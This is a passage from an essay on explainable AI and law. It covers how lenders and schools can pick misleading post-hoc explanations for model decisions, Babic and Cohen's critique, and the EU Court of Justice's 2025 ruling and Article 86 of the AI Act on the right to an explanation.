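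*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) explains why this conflict is hard to manage. A model represents the world only coarsely and incompletely, which limits the reasons anyone can give for its decisions. Even within those limits, there is no single correct explanation to compare a company's explanation with. Since SHAP, LIME and other methods can give different scores for the same prediction, the company can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest. It can do this without falsifying anything, although people can also make explanations deliberately misleading.

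Mayo's 2025 talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* calls a related problem "explanation hacking". It compares this to researchers who test two algorithms many times and report only the cases in which their favourite wins. Each reported result may be correct, but readers can't judge it without knowing what the researchers left out. Similarly, a refused applicant who receives one chart can't tell whether the lender produced five others.

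A readable model reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. The explanation has to match the rule that makes the decision, but the bank can still choose between its postcode rule and its branch rule, which are equally accurate for existing customers, and "your branch" may sound more acceptable than "your postcode". With either rule, the reason given would be true of the deployed model, and anyone with a copy of the rule could check that and ask why the bank chose it.

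Von Luxburg concluded that there is little point in trying to guarantee good explanations in adversarial settings, and Hullman adds that laws granting a right to explanation do not account for this. This is a good objection to laws that let the company choose the explanation, but it applies less to tests that an outsider can repeat. A regulator could choose the method, its settings and the applications before seeing any results, or it could change the postcodes itself and record the scores. Both require access to the model, which an individual applicant is unlikely to get.

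### Which reasons the law should accept

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, the lawyers Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that post hoc explanations often do not satisfy a legal duty to give reasons. They imagine a law school that selects students by their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test. On 150 invented applicants, a readable linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network.

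The line is accurate for applicants near the middle of the range. For someone with an LSAT score of 175, it puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. An applicant who relied on this explanation could spend a year working toward a grade average that is too low.

A tool like LIME would fit a new line for each applicant, which reduces this problem. Babic and Cohen object that applicants would receive inconsistent rules, none of which the school used, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". But different explanations aren't always inconsistent. If extra income raises an applicant's score up to £40,000 and lowers it above that, it is correct to tell one applicant that more income would help and another that it would hurt. Babic and Cohen have a stronger argument when they say that explanations should help people plan, because a line that is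 accurate only near one case can't predict the effect of a large change.

Babic and Cohen also discuss Gillian Hadfield's opposing view that a decision needs a justification that follows the community's rules, even if that justification is not the reason that produced the decision. On this view, a bank could cite any legitimate ground consistent with the facts, such as a low income or credit score.

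They reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but blames the distance between the aircraft, the follower will misjudge what the leader does next, and the two may crash. They also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never applies this reason to white defendants. The pattern is discriminatory even though each sentence has an acceptable justification.

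The bank's refusal letter supports their side. The letter might satisfy Hadfield, because debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but an applicant who acted on the letter would still be refused.

The law often accepts the reasons judges state because judges may not know their own motives. Babic and Cohen see no need to do the same with algorithms, since a readable model can provide the real reasons. But they don't want to require readable models everywhere, because this could reduce accuracy and hinder innovation. They tentatively favour banning opaque models in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or fair procedure.

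Scholars had disagreed about whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

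Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a further right to people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify how closely the explanation must match the model's calculation.

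The Court's phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring faithfulness. A letter that gave the northern applicant's debts as the reason for refusal would probably not meet that standard. A letter might meet it by saying that the same applicant would have got the loan with a southern postcode, and a court could check this by changing only the postcode and running the model again.
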